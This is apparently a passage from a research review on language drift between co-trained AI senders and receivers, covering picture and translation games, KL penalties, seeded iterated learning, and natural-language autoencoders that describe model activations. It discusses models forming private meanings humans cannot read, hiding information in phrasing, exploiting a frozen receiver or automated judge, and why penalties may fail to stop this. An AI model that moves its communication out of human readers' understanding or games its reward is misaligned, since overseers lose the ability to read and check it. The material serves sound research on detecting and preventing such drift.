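How well a method works with its co-trained receiver poorly predicts how well it works with people. The invented code scored highest with its own receiver, but people could only guess what it meant. The noisy-channel reranker worked best with people, despite having one of the lower scores with its own receiver.

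### Three kinds of drift

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three ways a sender can drift from human language. The first, structural drift, is a loss of fluency or grammar, which $\log p(m)$ measures. Without a KL penalty, the captioner trained on reward produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. Its score of −442 is partly due to length, since the log-probabilities of the words add up.

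In this paper, semantic drift means that a message's literal meaning no longer fits the target picture. The researchers measure it with $\log p(m\mid i)$, the log-probability that a separate captioning model assigns to the message $m$ given the target picture $i$. They also count the words the message shares with the human captions. One product-of-experts reranker sent "the tent is in the tree", apparently using "tree" for the ground. Its messages had an average log-probability of −8.79, compared with −7.72 for the captioner alone.

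These scores identify the worst senders but don't rank the usable ones well. The noisy-channel reranker writes less fluently than the captioner alone and scores lower on fit to the picture, yet people do 8 points better with it. Neither score accounts for the other picture, so a caption true of both pictures can score perfectly.

Pragmatic drift occurs when a person and the sender interpret a message differently. Measuring it directly would require knowing exactly how the person understood each message, so the researchers instead subtract people's success rate from the co-trained receiver's and take a positive difference as a sign of drift.

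The proxy, the trained receiver's success rate minus people's, can be zero even when a pair has developed some private meanings, because people read ordinary captions better than these small networks do. When the simple rule chose the captions, people succeeded 87% of the time and a receiver trained on those captions succeeded 73% of the time, a difference of −14 points. The rule couldn't adapt to anyone, so no private meaning was possible. A change in the difference as training varies is therefore better evidence of private meaning than whether the difference is positive or negative.

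### Choosing only among captions that people wrote

To test whether pragmatic drift could occur alone, the researchers gave the product-of-experts reranker the target's human captions instead of the captioner's output. The sender could only choose from about five captions, so it couldn't write an ungrammatical or false message.

They then varied which parts of the two players they trained. Both players process pictures with a ResNet, an image network already trained on a large collection of photographs. In the first version, both image networks stayed fixed, and the sender learned only which caption to choose. The second version also trained the sender's image network, and the third trained both image networks. The receiver learned alongside the sender in every version.

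| What the reward could change | Co-trained receiver | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of caption | 88% | 92% | −4 points |
| Also the sender's image network | 92% | 90% | +2 points |
| Also the receiver's image network | 96% | 88% | +8 points |

As the pair gained more freedom to adapt, the trained receiver improved and people did slightly worse. The available captions stayed the same and people read them in the ordinary way, so any real decline in people's success must come from the sender choosing captions that worked for its partner but were less useful to a person.

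That 4-point decline may be due to chance. If each version received 400 human judgements, as in the main study, the standard error of the drop is about 2 points. The 8-point difference in the last version is much too large to be due to chance.

The rise in the trained receiver's score may not come entirely from private meanings either. With captions chosen by the simple rule, a receiver whose image network stayed fixed scored 73%. The frozen receiver, whose image network had trained on such captions before its weights were fixed, scored 82%. Better processing of the pictures probably explains much of that 9-point gap. It could also explain some of the rise from 92% to 96% when the ablation let the receiver's image network train.

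### What "Mike has a hat" may have conveyed

This experiment produced the caption "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures but still led the trained receiver to the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the sender and receiver might have taken the caption to mean that Mike has a yellow hat, or that the pixels of the target picture have lower intensity. They didn't test which one was right.

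A convention of this kind could form without anyone designing it. Suppose early in training the sender happens to use hat captions slightly more often when the target is the darker picture. The receiver then gets more reward by picking the darker picture whenever it reads "hat". This makes hat captions more rewarding for dark targets, so the sender uses them more, and the habit strengthens on both sides. Picking between two pictures takes only one bit of information, and a choice among five captions can carry up to 2.3 bits. Most delegated tasks have far more than two possible outcomes, so a convention this simple would do much less to determine the outcome in a real agent system.

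A rough calculation shows how often the sender might have relied on such captions. If people guessed whenever a caption fitted both pictures equally well and were otherwise always right, their 88% success rate in the last version would mean that 24% of the captions fitted both pictures equally well. To reach 96% overall, the trained receiver would have to be right on at least 83% of those.

Earlier work makes a low-level cue such as brightness more plausible. In *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018), pairs of agents learned to communicate about photographs using single invented symbols. Given random noise instead of photographs, the pairs still succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After successful training, the sender and receiver represented the similarities between images in almost the same way (a correlation of 0.98), but these similarities matched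 those in the original image features much less closely (0.33). The agents weren't constrained by the ordinary meanings of English words, so the experiment shows only that such a pair can rely on cues unrelated to the objects in a picture.

Training both image networks may make this easier. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (Ohmer, Marino and colleagues, 2021) reports that partners whose image networks learned during the game came to represent pictures more similarly. The agents in that study also used invented symbols, but the finding fits the caption experiment, where the difference was largest when both image networks could change.

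The hat example could be tested directly by keeping the caption and editing the pictures. If swapping the brightness of the two pictures changed the receiver's pick but swapping the colours of the hats didn't, brightness would be the better explanation.

### Private convention or different perception

Brandizzi's (2023) review of the field, *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication*, follows the paper in attributing pragmatic drift to the sender and receiver adapting to each other. But the proxy compares a network with people, and a network may detect details in a picture that people overlook, regardless of who wrote the caption.

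Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022), in *Communication breakdown*, found a large difference in how well a network and people used the same captions, even though the captioning and retrieval models had not been trained together. They gave captions from an existing captioner to an existing image retriever, which had to find one video frame among ten from the same scene. On cases selected so that the retriever was right half the time, people given the same captions were right 12.8% of the time, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. With human captions, people scored 54.3% and the retriever 16.3%.

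The captioner wrote plain English without seeing the other nine frames, so it wasn't trying to distinguish its frame from them. Both networks relied on versions of the same image encoder, CLIP, which may have let the retriever use details that people couldn't recover from the words. Current models may have similar advantages when they read each other's text. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a GPT receiver consistently beat people at interpreting a GPT sender's descriptions.

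The frozen receiver helps separate the two explanations because it has the same design as the co-trained receiver and started from the same image network, but never trained with the senders in the first table. With the product-of-experts reranker, the co-trained receiver scored 92%, while the frozen receiver and people both scored 81%. If the gap arose because networks extracted more information from the pictures than people do, the frozen receiver should also have scored higher than people. Most of the 11-point difference therefore seems to depend on the pair having trained together.

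For the caption experiment, the paper doesn't report the same check on the versions that also trained the image networks, where it would be most useful. The frozen receiver scored 85% when the sender learned only which human caption to choose. Without a matching score for the other versions, we can't say how much of the 8-point difference is a private convention and how much comes from how networks process images.

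### Training against a frozen receiver

Freezing the receiver stops changes in how it interprets messages, as in the two-button game. According to *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), this "largely prevents semantic drift". Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of their senders using rewards from the frozen receiver.

| Sender | People, after co-training | Frozen receiver, after training against it | People, after training against it |
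|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner trained on reward, with KL penalty | 69% | 81% | 75% |
| Reward mixed with a little caption training | 71% | 80% | 68% |
| Product-of-experts reranker | 81% | 93% | 86% |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 86% | 88% | 87% |

People did better with three of the four senders, although chance could easily explain one of those gains. The researchers conclude that the frozen receiver helps weaker senders. That conclusion holds for the captioner with the KL penalty, but not for the sender that mixed reward with caption training.

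Training the product-of-experts reranker against the frozen receiver raised its success with that receiver from 81% to 93%, and with people from 81% to 86%. Less than half of the improvement carried over to people. Some of the gain came from the sender learning to communicate better, and the rest from it learning what this particular receiver responded to.

The noisy-channel reranker left a difference of only 1 point, perhaps because of how it scores captions. Let $s$ be a caption, $u$ the two pictures, $u_t$ the target picture and $t$ its position. The probability of sending $s$ is

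$$\pi(s\mid u,t)\propto p(t\mid s,u)\,p(s\mid u_t).$$

The last term is the captioner's own probability for the caption. The term before it is the sender's estimate of the chance that a receiver reading $s$ would pick the target. A caption that matches both pictures equally gets ½ on that estimate, so this term favors captions that distinguish them. The product-of-experts reranker lacks this term, so it can learn to send any caption that has earned reward for similar pairs of pictures.

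After co-training, people succeeded 86% of the time with captions from the noisy channel and 78% of the time with captions from a version of the product-of-experts reranker that used the same captioner term and also drew 20 candidates. When both senders chose among human captions instead, the product of experts did better, with 93% against 88%. Modelling the receiver may therefore help mainly by weeding out captions that describe the target badly. It protects less against private meanings, because the sender learns its model of the receiver from the same reward. If the receiver reads "hat" in an unusual way, the model can learn that reading too.

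*Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) examines why a frozen receiver can reward bad messages. The senders described one of three images of coloured shapes. When a sender could use about 51,000 word fragments, it succeeded in 94% of new games with the receiver it had trained against, but in only 36% with another receiver that had learned the same language separately, compared with 33% for guessing. The messages were mostly nonsense, and only 1% of their fragments belonged to the language of the game. The frozen receiver had never learned to be unsure about unfamiliar text, so it responded very confidently to some nonsense strings, and the sender found the ones that made it pick the right image.

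Averaging the judgements of 30 receivers narrowed the difference considerably. The receivers agreed about ordinary descriptions but disagreed about strange ones, so a nonsense string that worked on one of them earned less reward. The rerankers in the picture game can't send nonsense, because their captions come from a captioner or from people. But ordinary words also leave some room to exploit one receiver's habits. When Wang and colleagues limited the sender to their game's 15 words, it succeeded in 90% of new games with the training receiver and 80% with the other one.

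Training with a frozen receiver can still make messages clearer to people. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) trained a captioner against a frozen retriever based on CLIP, which had learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts. People then used captions to find a picture among ten similar ones. They succeeded 47.6% of the time with the trained captioner's captions, 36.2% with the original captioner's, and 42.8% with human captions. The human captions came from web pages and were often vague out of context. For a picture with the human caption "digital art selected for the #", the trained captioner wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars".

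This receiver had learned from far more varied text than the one in the picture game, so it may have had fewer quirks for the sender to exploit. The training also corrected an obvious weakness in the original captions. If a sender already writes clear messages, such training has less to correct, and a larger share of any improvement may come from exploiting the receiver's quirks.

The senders and receivers in the picture game were small even for 2020. Each processed text with a single-layer recurrent network, and the captioner had learned English only from descriptions of these scenes. A model with a much stronger language prior might stay closer to ordinary meanings. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, trained a sender with about 7 billion parameters to describe objects in photographs. Their receiver imitated where people look as they hear each word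 of a description. People's success rose from 75.2% to as much as 80.0%, while the average description shrank from 15.4 words to as few as 4.0. The receiver stayed frozen while the sender learned, so we can't tell from this result whether a sender of this size would form private conventions with a partner that was also learning.

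## A translation game in which fluency survived and meaning did not

Lazaridou and colleagues had to infer drift from how often people picked the right picture, because a picture has no single correct caption. A French sentence comes much closer to having one correct English translation. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) used translation to test an obvious remedy for drift, rewarding the sender for writing natural English. The messages then read much more like English, but they still lost part of the meaning of the French.

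### From French to German by way of English

The sender translates a French sentence into English. The receiver sees only the English and translates it into German. Both are small recurrent networks. The researchers first trained each one separately to translate, using transcripts of TED talks, and then trained the two together on Multi30k, a collection of 30,000 pictures with captions in several languages. They used the English captions only to check the messages.

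The sender's basic reward is the log-probability that the receiver gives to the correct German caption $g$ after reading the message $m$. The receiver learns by ordinary supervised training to make that caption more probable, so it adapts to whatever the sender writes. Two further terms are optional:

$$R=\log p_B(g\mid m)+\beta_{LM}\log p_{LM}(m)+\beta_G\log p_G(i\mid m).$$

The middle term is a fluency reward, the log-probability that a separate language model assigns to the message. The last term is a grounding reward from a model that matches captions with pictures. It is high when the message fits the picture $i$ that the French caption describes.

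Lee and colleagues measured both steps with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its words and short phrases also appear in a human translation. German BLEU measures how well the pair does its task, and a fall in English BLEU shows drift. The table gives results with a fluency model trained on Wikipedia text.

| What trained on the captions | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
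| Neither player | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Receiver only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, on the German alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with the grounding reward | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with the fluency reward | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with both rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Without the extra rewards, the pair lost more than half of its English score, and its German score was only about 2 points higher than with training the receiver alone. The pairs that kept more of their English also translated better, so good translation didn't require drift here. Perhaps the receiver could use more of what it had already learned when the messages stayed close to English.

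In one of the unconstrained pairs, the sender had started to write "punk" for "child". For the French caption meaning "a child sitting on a rock formation", it wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the receiver produced the correct German for "a child sits on a rock". The sender used "punk" for 15 of the 35 development-set captions that had "child" in the English version. Nothing in the training data connected the two words, so the pair must have formed the link while training together.

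### What the fluency reward restored

BLEU falls both when grammar breaks down and when meaning changes, so the English scores alone can't show whether the fluency reward improved the grammar or preserved the meaning. Counting individual words is more informative. Lee and colleagues checked how often words from human translations of TED-talk sentences also appeared in the sender's messages.

| Type of word | German alone | With fluency reward | With both rewards |
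|---|---|---|---|
| "To" | 22% | 55% | 62% |
| Determiners ("a", "the") | 57% | 72% | 74% |
| Nouns | 38% | 39% | 43% |
| Verbs | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| Adjectives | 32% | 21% | 33% |

The fluency reward brought back the small words that make a sentence grammatical, but it restored almost no nouns or verbs, and adjectives became rarer. With this reward, the sender turned "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table" into "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", followed by stray quotation marks. The German translation also left out "black". Quotation marks are common in the text that trains many language models, so the sender probably earned fluency reward by adding them.

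The pair with only the fluency reward also scored slightly better on naturalness than the pair with both rewards, so choosing between them by fluency would have selected the pair whose English had drifted further from the human captions.

Some of the lost meaning was left out, as with the black jacket's missing adjective, rather than put into a private code. The researchers did see swaps like "punk" in pairs with the fluency reward, but less often than in unconstrained pairs, and they saw none in pairs with both rewards. They give no count for these two groups. The gap also narrowed when the fluency model had learned from picture captions, a better match than Wikipedia. English BLEU then reached 25.05 without grounding and 26.24 with it, close to the 27.18 at the start.

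### Why natural wording doesn't fix meaning

Suppose the sender and receiver swap two messages, $m_1$ and $m_2$. The sender writes each one where it used to write the other, and the receiver responds to each as it used to respond to the other. The task reward stays the same, as it did when a pair swapped "push red" and "push blue". If $P(m)$ is how often the sender used a message before the swap, the average fluency reward changes by

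$$\beta_{LM}\,[P(m_1)-P(m_2)]\,[\log p_{LM}(m_2)-\log p_{LM}(m_1)].$$

This is zero if the two messages are equally natural, or if the sender used them equally often, however odd one of them sounds. A pair that swapped "boy" and "girl" in all its captions would lose almost nothing, since both words are common and fit the same sentences.

When the messages differ in both respects, the fluency reward favours using the more natural message in the more common situation, which constrains meaning to some extent. Children appear often in picture captions and punks rarely do, so a model trained on captions would penalise a sender that kept writing "punk". That may be partly why the caption-trained models worked better. But this constraint comes from word frequencies, so the reward does not penalise a sender that swaps the meanings of words while still using each word about as often as expected.

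A KL penalty has the same weakness if its reference is a language model that sees only the message. Such a penalty combines the fluency term with the entropy of the sender's messages, a measure of their variety, and a swap changes neither. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) tried this penalty in the translation game in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*. It produced worse English and worse German than no penalty. They think this was mainly because the entropy term pushed the sender towards more varied messages. When they removed that term, both scores were better than with no penalty.

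The grounding reward can detect a swap because it depends on both the message and the picture. If the sender calls a boy "a girl", the matching model gives the picture a lower score. However, grounding doesn't ensure correct grammar, and English BLEU was 14.20 with grounding alone. It also checks only what the matching model can recognise in a picture. A caption like "Mike has a hat" would pass this check but could still carry a private meaning.

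### A penalty that takes the situation into account

The KL penalty in current language-model training does see the situation. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, give the usual objective, in which $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the model's text, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\,[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

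*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that trainers often estimate the penalty one token at a time. They take the log-probability that the model gave to the token it wrote, subtract the log-probability that the reference model gives to the same token after the same prompt and preceding text, and multiply by $\beta$. A sender's prompt includes the task it is dividing up, so using a familiar sentence in the wrong situation raises the penalty.

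An invented example from the strategy game shows how strong the response is. Suppose that when the enemy has cavalry, the reference model writes "build spearmen" with probability 0.9 and "build swordmen" with probability 0.1. A sender that always writes "build spearmen" in this situation has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/0.9)\approx0.1$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A sender that has swapped the two orders always writes "build swordmen", for a divergence of $\ln(1/0.1)\approx2.3$ nats. The swap therefore adds about 2.2 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.022 if $\beta$ is 0.01.

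A win in that game earned 2 points more than any other result, so the pair could make up the 0.022 by winning 1.1 percentage points more of its games. If the swapped orders raised its win rate by more than that, the penalty wouldn't prevent the swap. When the swapped orders bring no advantage, even a tiny penalty makes English the better choice for the pair as a whole. But a pair that has already settled on the swapped orders may keep using them. If the sender alone went back to English, the receiver would build the wrong units, and the extra losses could easily lower the pair's score by more than 0.022.

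A penalty on the receiver helps differently, by acting directly on how the receiver reads the words. Its prompt contains the message, so the penalty compares the receiver's response to "build swordmen" with its response before training. This preserves any misreading the receiver began with, and a large enough gain can outweigh this penalty too.

Private meanings that leave the plain reading intact incur an even smaller penalty. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write "the 2019 figures" and "figures for 2019". A sender that uses the first phrase only for the audited figures and the second only for the draft incurs a penalty of $\ln 2\approx0.7$ nats each time, which lowers the reward by 0.007 at the same $\beta$. The penalty is weakest where the reference model gives two wordings equal probability, which is also where a human reader is least likely to notice a pattern.

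### How current training uses the penalty

Many recent training runs set $\beta$ below 0.01 or leave the penalty out. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses 0.001 on problems with checkable answers, where the swap in the example would incur a penalty of 0.002, and no penalty in its main results on other problems. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also uses no penalty by default. Shah and colleagues note that Prime-RL, a popular training library, seems to have removed its KL term. The penalty is still more common in training on human preferences, where *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it as typical. We can't tell from these examples what share of all runs omit the penalty, but we can't assume that a system trained on task results has one.

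Developers have practical reasons for leaving out the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites researchers who consider it too conservative for long chains of thought, and Shah and colleagues mention that dropping it saves memory. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty made little difference to a small model's results. In *APO* (2025), models that handle images and text learned reasoning tasks faster without it, but their training was less stable and they did worse on general benchmarks. These comparisons score the answers, so a developer who relied on them could drop the penalty without learning whether words had kept their meanings.

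Even when a run reports a penalty, the penalty may do little to keep the model close to the original. Shah and colleagues show that when the simplest estimate of the KL divergence is added directly to the training loss, its gradient averages zero, so on average it has no effect and only adds noise. According to *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), some versions of GRPO, a widely used training method, can also take the current model as the reference. The penalty then no longer measures distance from the original model, so small changes can add up. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group of answers, so a coefficient there doesn't convert into reward as simply as in the example.

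Experiments on other kinds of unwanted change give mixed results. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning, and larger coefficients generally kept models closer to their original behaviour, whether the change was harmful or useful. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), models rewarded for their own confidence became overconfident and repetitive in their choices, and a penalty of 0.005 delayed this but didn't prevent it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 on models that had learned to exploit an automated judge, and they exploited it about as much at every weight. None of these experiments involved delegation messages, but they give little reason to expect a small penalty to prevent unwanted change when the reward for it is strong.

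### Seeded iterated learning

Lu and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs neither a reference model nor pictures. It borrows from iterated learning, a theory of how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. A learner who hears only a limited number of examples tends to pick up regular patterns and miss irregular ones. In seeded iterated learning, the first generation is a pair of models that already know English. Each round has four steps:

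1. Copy the current pair (the students) to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for a while, which improves their results but starts to distort their English.
3. Have the teacher sender translate training sentences, and train the student sender to imitate those translations for a small number of steps.
4. Keep the student sender fixed while the student receiver learns to work with it.

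The students then become the starting point for the next round. In the translation game, the teachers trained for 4,000 steps, the student sender imitated them for 200, and the student receiver adapted for 300.

The main competing method was supervised self-play, which trains on the task while replaying the original human translations. A weight sets how much the human data counts. Lu and colleagues show that this replay is closely related to a KL penalty with the two distributions in the opposite order. Because the human data pairs each English sentence with its French original, it ties words to situations, which a fluency reward can't do.

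The next table compares the methods. The researchers measured meaning by giving each message to a separate model that had to pick the right picture out of 20, so guessing would succeed 5% of the time. The unnaturalness score is the negative log-likelihood of the message under a language model, so a lower score means a more fluent message.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU | Picture found | Unnaturalness |
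|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 29.39 | 15.68 | 21.9% | 2.49 |
| Task only | 14.5 | 27.11 | 9.7% | 5.33 |
| Self-play, human data weight 0.1 | 19.16 | 27.43 | 13.6% | 4.05 |
| Self-play, weight 1 | 29.73 | 27.35 | 23.7% | 2.59 |
| Self-play, weight 5 | 30.84 | 24.64 | 23.5% | 2.51 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.29 | 21.7% | 2.15 |

Seeded iterated learning gave the best German and the most natural English. Fluency improved, while the English score and the result on the picture test, which is the measure of meaning here, stayed at their starting levels. Self-play with a weight of 1 did slightly better on the picture test but lost about 1 point of German, so the two methods are closer than they look from the other columns.

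Human judgements don't settle that choice either. Lu and colleagues asked 22 people to compare pairs of English sentences. People who could see the French original preferred seeded iterated learning to the model before joint training in 60% of comparisons, but they preferred the earlier model in 59% when they saw only the English. Neither preference was statistically significant. In both tests, people clearly disliked the messages of the pair trained on the task alone.

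The remedy also has to continue for as long as the task training does. When the researchers stopped the rounds after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and went on with ordinary joint training, the English score began to drop sharply while the German score kept improving. So a model that has kept its English through long training can still drift once the rounds stop.

The imitation step filters out irregular language. After most rounds, the student's English was more natural than that of the teacher it had just imitated. But if a teacher always wrote "punk" for "child", the swap would be perfectly regular, and a student with enough practice would learn it. The student avoids this because it starts with its own English habits and imitates for only a few steps, and because the teacher hasn't had long to drift. A smaller test, a game in which the sender named the properties of objects, supports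 this explanation. Both scores fell when the teachers trained for too long in each round. The English also got worse with longer imitation when the students copied the teacher's full probabilities instead of only its chosen words.

Rare words remained a problem. For "a man in a harness climbing a rock wall", the sender trained with seeded iterated learning wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". The sender had already mistranslated this caption before joint training, as "a man named after a rock man", so there was little correct meaning to preserve.

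### Adding human data back

In a second paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) tested the two methods over longer training. Self-play kept its English for about 150,000 steps and then suddenly lost it, and the same thing happened when they repeated the training. Giving more weight to the human data only delayed the collapse and lowered the German score. Seeded iterated learning didn't collapse, but its sender assigned lower probabilities to real human translations, which suggests that its English had moved away from how people write.

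The combined method replays human translations while the teachers train on the task, and the students still learn only by imitating the teachers. It matched the other methods in German, avoided the collapse and finished with the highest English BLEU. It also assigned higher probabilities to human translations than plain seeded iterated learning did, but lower ones than self-play did.

The researchers suggested that the collapse came from a conflict between the two parts of self-play. Early in training, the changes that would improve the German were unrelated to those that would fit the human data better. Around the time the English collapsed, changes that would improve one began to make the other worse. This didn't happen in the combined method. The conflict may have arisen because the human data came from TED talks while the task used picture captions. The evidence that the conflict caused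 the collapse is a correlation in one game.

Replaying human data also requires records of what people would write in each situation. Translators have produced such records for centuries, but Hu and colleagues had to collect their own for the strategy game.

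## English descriptions passed between two language models trained together

People can't read a language model's internal states, so nobody has correct English descriptions of them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy describes a state in English, and the other rebuilds the state from the description alone. As in the translation game, the two learn together by passing English text, but they are modern language models with a much stronger language prior. The researchers, at Anthropic, trained versions of Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 this way. They wanted to see what a model represents but doesn't say, and they used the method in safety checks on Opus 4.6 before its release.

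### From an activation to English and back

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The sender (the paper's "activation verbalizer") takes in one activation in place of a word and writes four or five short snippets about it. The receiver (the "activation reconstructor") reads the snippets and outputs a list of numbers as long as the activation. Both start as copies of the target model, which produces the activations and stays fixed while they are trained.

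Let $h$ be the activation, $m$ the description and $AR(m)$ the receiver's reconstruction. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{h}\;\mathbb E_{m\sim AV(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\lVert h-AR(m)\rVert^2\big].$$

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E_h\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

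where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A receiver that ignored the description and always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The receiver learns by ordinary regression to rebuild the activation from the sender's description. The sender is trained with reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when the receiver's error is smaller. The translation game divided the learning the same way.

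Like the rewards in the earlier games, this loss would stay the same if the pair swapped two words in every description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even to be related in meaning to the activation. They rely on a warm start and a KL penalty to keep the text in English.

For the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text that broke off at random points. It wrote a summary of each, listing the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what came next. The last feature had to describe the end of the snippet. Claude saw the text but never the activations, so its summaries were guesses about what the target model might be representing. The sender then learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the receiver learned to rebuild the activations from the summaries. The pair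 typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 at this stage, and joint training raised the score to 0.6 to 0.8.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains that the KL penalty compares the sender's next-token probabilities with those it had after the warm start. That earlier version, the reference model, receives the same activation, so the penalty constrains meaning to some extent, unlike a fluency score. But the reference model learned from Claude's guesses, so the penalty also favours any mistakes it picked up from them.

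Early runs showed that the pair needed the warm start. Without it, the sender wrote nonsense at first because it had never received an activation in place of a word. Some of these runs ended in garbled text even though the variance explained went up, which shows that two models with a strong language prior can improve together without moving towards English. These runs aren't evidence of English drifting away from its meaning, since the text was nonsense from the start.

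Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough training would probably lead even a warm-started pair to use an unreadable code. They haven't seen this happen, but the quality of the writing declined steadily over their runs.

### Editing the description

The most direct evidence that words keep their meaning comes from changing them. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which the model tends to complete with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, the sender's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then gave the original and edited descriptions to the receiver. They took the difference between its two outputs,

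$$\Delta=AR(m_{\text{edited}})-AR(m_{\text{original}}),$$

and pushed the target model's activation in that direction:

$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. When $\alpha$ was 0.5 or higher, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. There would be no reason to expect this change if the receiver had come to use "mouse" for something unrelated to mice.

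The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The failures are harder to interpret than the successes because the receiver may have misread the edited words, but the researchers suggest other causes, such as a plan that is spread over several tokens or matters most at another layer. Replacing the activation outright with the receiver's reconstruction didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently changed it in Haiku 3.5, at a layer that earlier research had linked to planning rhymes.

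Because the edited description contained the word "mouse", the push might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt showed a reward for even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and pushed the activation accordingly. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a push in a random direction. The edit named no number, so the receiver must have turned "penalty" into something that affected the choice in the way the word suggests. However, the behaviour itself depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

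Šekrst and Geld object that this doesn't show the activation contained a belief about rewards. The model might respond to the push as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. Their objection matters for reading a model's thoughts, but less for whether words keep their meaning between a sender and a receiver, because on either interpretation the receiver treated "penalty" as a word for a penalty.

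*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds some broader evidence by using word analogies to test the mapping from activations to English. It finds compositional structure, meaning that parts of a description relate to parts of the activation in a regular way. However, the mapping could be regular without the words having their ordinary meanings. The edits are more informative on this point, but they cover only a few common words. In the strategy game, some words shifted in meaning much more than others, so the results for "mouse" and "penalty" don't show that the rest of the vocabulary keeps its ordinary meaning.

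### Deleting claims

The descriptions contain many false statements. For example, the sender wrongly described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning a particular source. To find out whether the receiver relied on such claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the text. They then deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became.

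Deleting true claims did more harm than deleting false ones. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers call the receiver only a weak check on any single claim.

Deleting true claims did more harm, which suggests that the receiver relies mostly on the parts of a description that a person could also rely on. But it seems to get something from related false claims too. Šekrst and Geld conclude that even a false claim helps if its wording leads the receiver to roughly the right activation, and that true claims help more because they are usually closest. They point out that training would have lowered the rate of false claims if the reward had worked against them, but the rate stayed roughly flat in Anthropic's runs. All the deleted claims were about the text itself, so the test can't show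 whether the receiver relies on claims about the model's reasoning.

### Rewriting descriptions without changing their meaning

A sender could also hide information in how it phrases a description, for instance by listing the snippets in a certain order or choosing one synonym over another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French before the receiver read them. These changes caused only small drops in the variance explained, and the drops didn't grow as training went on.

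Rewriting the description to make it coherent by removing contradictions also did substantial damage, as did condensing it to two or three sentences. The damage from both may have increased late in training. The researchers don't count these losses as clear evidence of a hidden code, because both changes remove information. Still, the loss from removing contradictions suggests that the receiver gets useful information from statements that can't all be true. It might treat them as several guesses about the same subject, as a careful human reader could.

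The small drops are good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. They are weaker evidence against changed meanings, because a faithful rewrite keeps the literal content of a message, whether or not it is true. If a pair of models used "punk" to mean "child", a translator would write "punk" in the French version too, and a receiver that could read French would still understand it as "child". Translation would also preserve a false claim that a text mentions a certain king.

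### What outside readers learn from the descriptions

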